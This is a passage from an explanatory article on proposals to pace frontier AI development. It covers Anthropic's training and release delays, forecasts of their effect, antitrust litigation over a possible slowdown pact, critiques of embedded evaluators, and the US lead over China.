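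Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Anthropic's smaller research projects continued, which will recover some of the lost time. He also wrote that the company had often given up revenue, or large parts of its lead, for its mission.

Other developers don't appear to have announced similar delays. Google DeepMind's head had welcomed Amodei's first essay, but the day before the second, the company credited self-improvement for a leap in the abilities of its Gemini models, Constantin reports. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, the same month Anthropic's release pause became public. The pauses were real and required some sacrifice, but each company decided on its own, and the pauses didn't bind the developers most likely to publish a dangerous model.

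### How much time the delays buy

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated the effects of Anthropic's measures. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives these median estimates:

| Measure | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |
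| Wait of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The estimates assume that the waits apply throughout the period of rapid progress and that, from January 2027, the longer wait covers every small improvement to a model. Lifland describes the estimates as highly uncertain.

By contrast, the group estimates that the six-week delay in pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research carries on, though it thinks the true figure is slightly higher. If that is roughly right, the delay hurts Anthropic less than Amodei suggests, but it also gains less time. The security work could still be worthwhile, particularly if it stops someone from stealing the model.

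Andrew Yoon, research director of the non-profit CivAI, thinks neither a 14-day wait nor a wait of 60 to 90 days is enough. He told reporters that Amodei's proposals could still let the industry come dangerously close to the full self-improvement that Amodei opposes, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic推迟下一代AI模型训练至明年1月 呼吁立法限制AI自我进化* (2026). Lifland also wants a longer wait, but welcomes the 14-day experiment as practice.

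Lifland also disagrees with Amodei about what to limit. Amodei would tie each step forward to safety standards, whereas Lifland's group prefers to cap the computing power that companies spend on AI research. One advantage of a cap in an agreement between rivals is that outsiders can count chips more easily than they can judge whether a safety case is good enough. But a cap would slow harmless research as well as dangerous research, and it would give companies less reason to improve their safeguards.

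### Whether competitors may agree to slow down

When rival companies agree to improve their products more slowly, customers may get worse products than they would under competition. Competition law exists largely to prevent such agreements. Amodei acknowledged in his September essay that some kinds of coordination would be "legally challenging". He asked for the government's help and for a narrow antitrust waiver for certain conversations about safety.

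Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or for legislation. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (which includes xAI) in a federal court in California. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the consumers accuse the companies of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products, in breach of section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against such agreements. They want triple damages and a court order requiring the companies to stop.

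The complaint relies almost entirely on public statements. It treats Amodei's essay as an offer and Altman's response as an acceptance, and uses the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. It does not claim that their safety concerns are fake.

The consumers have to prove there was an agreement. Section 1 does not forbid a company to slow down on its own, even if it has read a rival's essay and hopes the rival will slow down too. OpenAI's and Anthropic's pauses had different causes, dates and lengths, which makes them look like separate decisions, but a court might see the weeks of private talks as evidence of an agreement.

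If there was an agreement, good intentions may not be enough to defend it. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was the danger. An agreement on how to test models is probably easier to defend than one on how fast to build them, since industries often set technical standards together.

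The lawsuit could make cooperation harder even if it fails, because the threat of lawsuits penalizes companies that cooperate rather than the one that cheats. Suppose the expected cost of lawsuits reduces the payoff when everyone waits in the first waiting game from 4 to 3.5. A company then does better by waiting only if the chance that all the others wait is above 80%, rather than 67%. With four rivals, each must be about 95% likely to wait. If the expected cost reaches 1, waiting is never better than moving.

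Companies could use a formal exemption to hide an ordinary cartel. Guidance from regulators would carry less of that risk, and could reassure companies that want to share evidence of danger, as the remedy for the unilateralist's curse requires. But guidance seems less likely to protect an agreement to limit the speed of progress. A law requiring each company to slow down would avoid the problem, because the companies would be obeying the government rather than making a deal with one another.

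### Who should set the pace

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), political scientist Dave Karpf objects to letting the companies design their own restraints. He accepts that Amodei is sincere, but argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company would revise any that got in its way. Anthropic was ahead of its rivals and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for everyone to slow down.

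Karpf is particularly doubtful about embedded evaluators. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but the government requires banks to accept those supervisors and can impose heavy fines. Karpf expects that an evaluator who works alongside Anthropic's staff for a fraction of their pay will eventually apply for a job there. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's audits of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001.

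Amodei partly addresses this in his second essay. He now wants a law that requires developers to use the evaluators and lets the government act on what they find. He also wants federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed, and says companies that follow them should still be liable for harm. The problem of who pays the evaluators remains, though a government could collect a fee from developers and hire the evaluators itself.

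Anthropic's recent conduct gives Karpf some support. 凤凰网科技 reports that METR found Anthropic's models had improved over the past year at nearly twice the earlier rate, mostly because the company used its own AI for research. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered important, saying it was commercially sensitive. Evaluators can tell rivals that a company is keeping its promises only if the company lets them explain their conclusion.

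According to 爱范儿, Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI said that Amodei's position contradicts some of Anthropic's past lobbying. A draft bill that Anthropic promoted would have narrowed the government's power to intervene and limited what states could do. A spokesperson replied that the company's view of regulating before harm occurs has changed in recent years. Legislators will be able to test this claim by seeing which bills Anthropic supports.

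Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei about state laws and liability but doubts his strategy. Amodei argues that keeping Anthropic at the frontier supports a "race to the top", in which one company's good practices spread to others. For example, he asks new employees who chose Anthropic for one of its safety practices to explain this to the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice.

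This can raise other developers' deployment thresholds without an agreement, so it poses no antitrust problem. However, it works best on companies that recruit from the same people, and it may have little effect on a laboratory in Beijing.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which encourages others to race. He considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate, so he doesn't think getting others to match them is worth the extra speed. He adds that a company could set an example from second place. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field and that a company can have some influence without leading, but thinks the leader has more.

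Amodei and Mowshowitz disagree most about how much careful work can achieve. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small", but Mowshowitz says he asserts this without arguing for it. If Amodei is right, keeping a careful company in the lead is worthwhile. If good engineering and moderate caution can't make superintelligence safe, a careful leader only brings the danger sooner.

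### The lead over developers outside the agreement

Even a perfect agreement among the leading companies would last only until someone outside it caught up. Suppose the leaders are six months ahead, and outsiders continue at the speed the leaders used to have. If the leaders stop completely, the outsiders catch up in six months. If the leaders continue at half speed, it takes a year, and at three quarters speed, two years. In each case, when the outsiders catch up, the leaders are six months behind where they would otherwise have been, so the agreement can't delay a capability by more than the length of their lead.

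Lifland therefore considers a slowdown in the United States alone insufficient. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, and the American lead over China is much shorter than that. On this view, Amodei relies too little on an international agreement.

*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) is more optimistic because the United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese one, which might let it do research 1.9 times as fast. If so, it could slow to just over half its full speed and still progress as fast as the Chinese one. Parrack adds that steadier progress might lose little time anyway, since failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months.

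However, open models, most of them Chinese, were no further behind in hacking in late 2026 than a year earlier, although such an advantage should have widened the American lead. One likely reason is that copying a model is cheaper than inventing one. This helps a slowdown, because followers who depend on copying will slow down too if the leaders do. It also means that the lead could disappear overnight if someone steals the weights. Parrack sees this risk as another reason to slow down, since a slowdown would give American laboratories time to improve their security, as Anthropic says it is doing.

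An agreement that included China would remove much of this limit. The US and Chinese governments held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents during a state visit to Washington in September 2026. Amodei praised the move in a footnote to his second essay.

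A hotline could help each government tell an accident from an attack, and regular contact might make later promises easier to believe. But by early December 2026, the two governments had announced no agreement limiting what companies in either country could train or release, and no way for either government to check whether the other side was slowing down.

Lifland would seek such an agreement by first pausing American AI research, to show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiating. If China still seemed determined to race, American companies would resume, as slowly as they could without falling behind. Amodei rejects a pause because he fears that an authoritarian state would build powerful AI first. With a lead of only a few months, the United States would have to find out quickly whether China was willing to wait.
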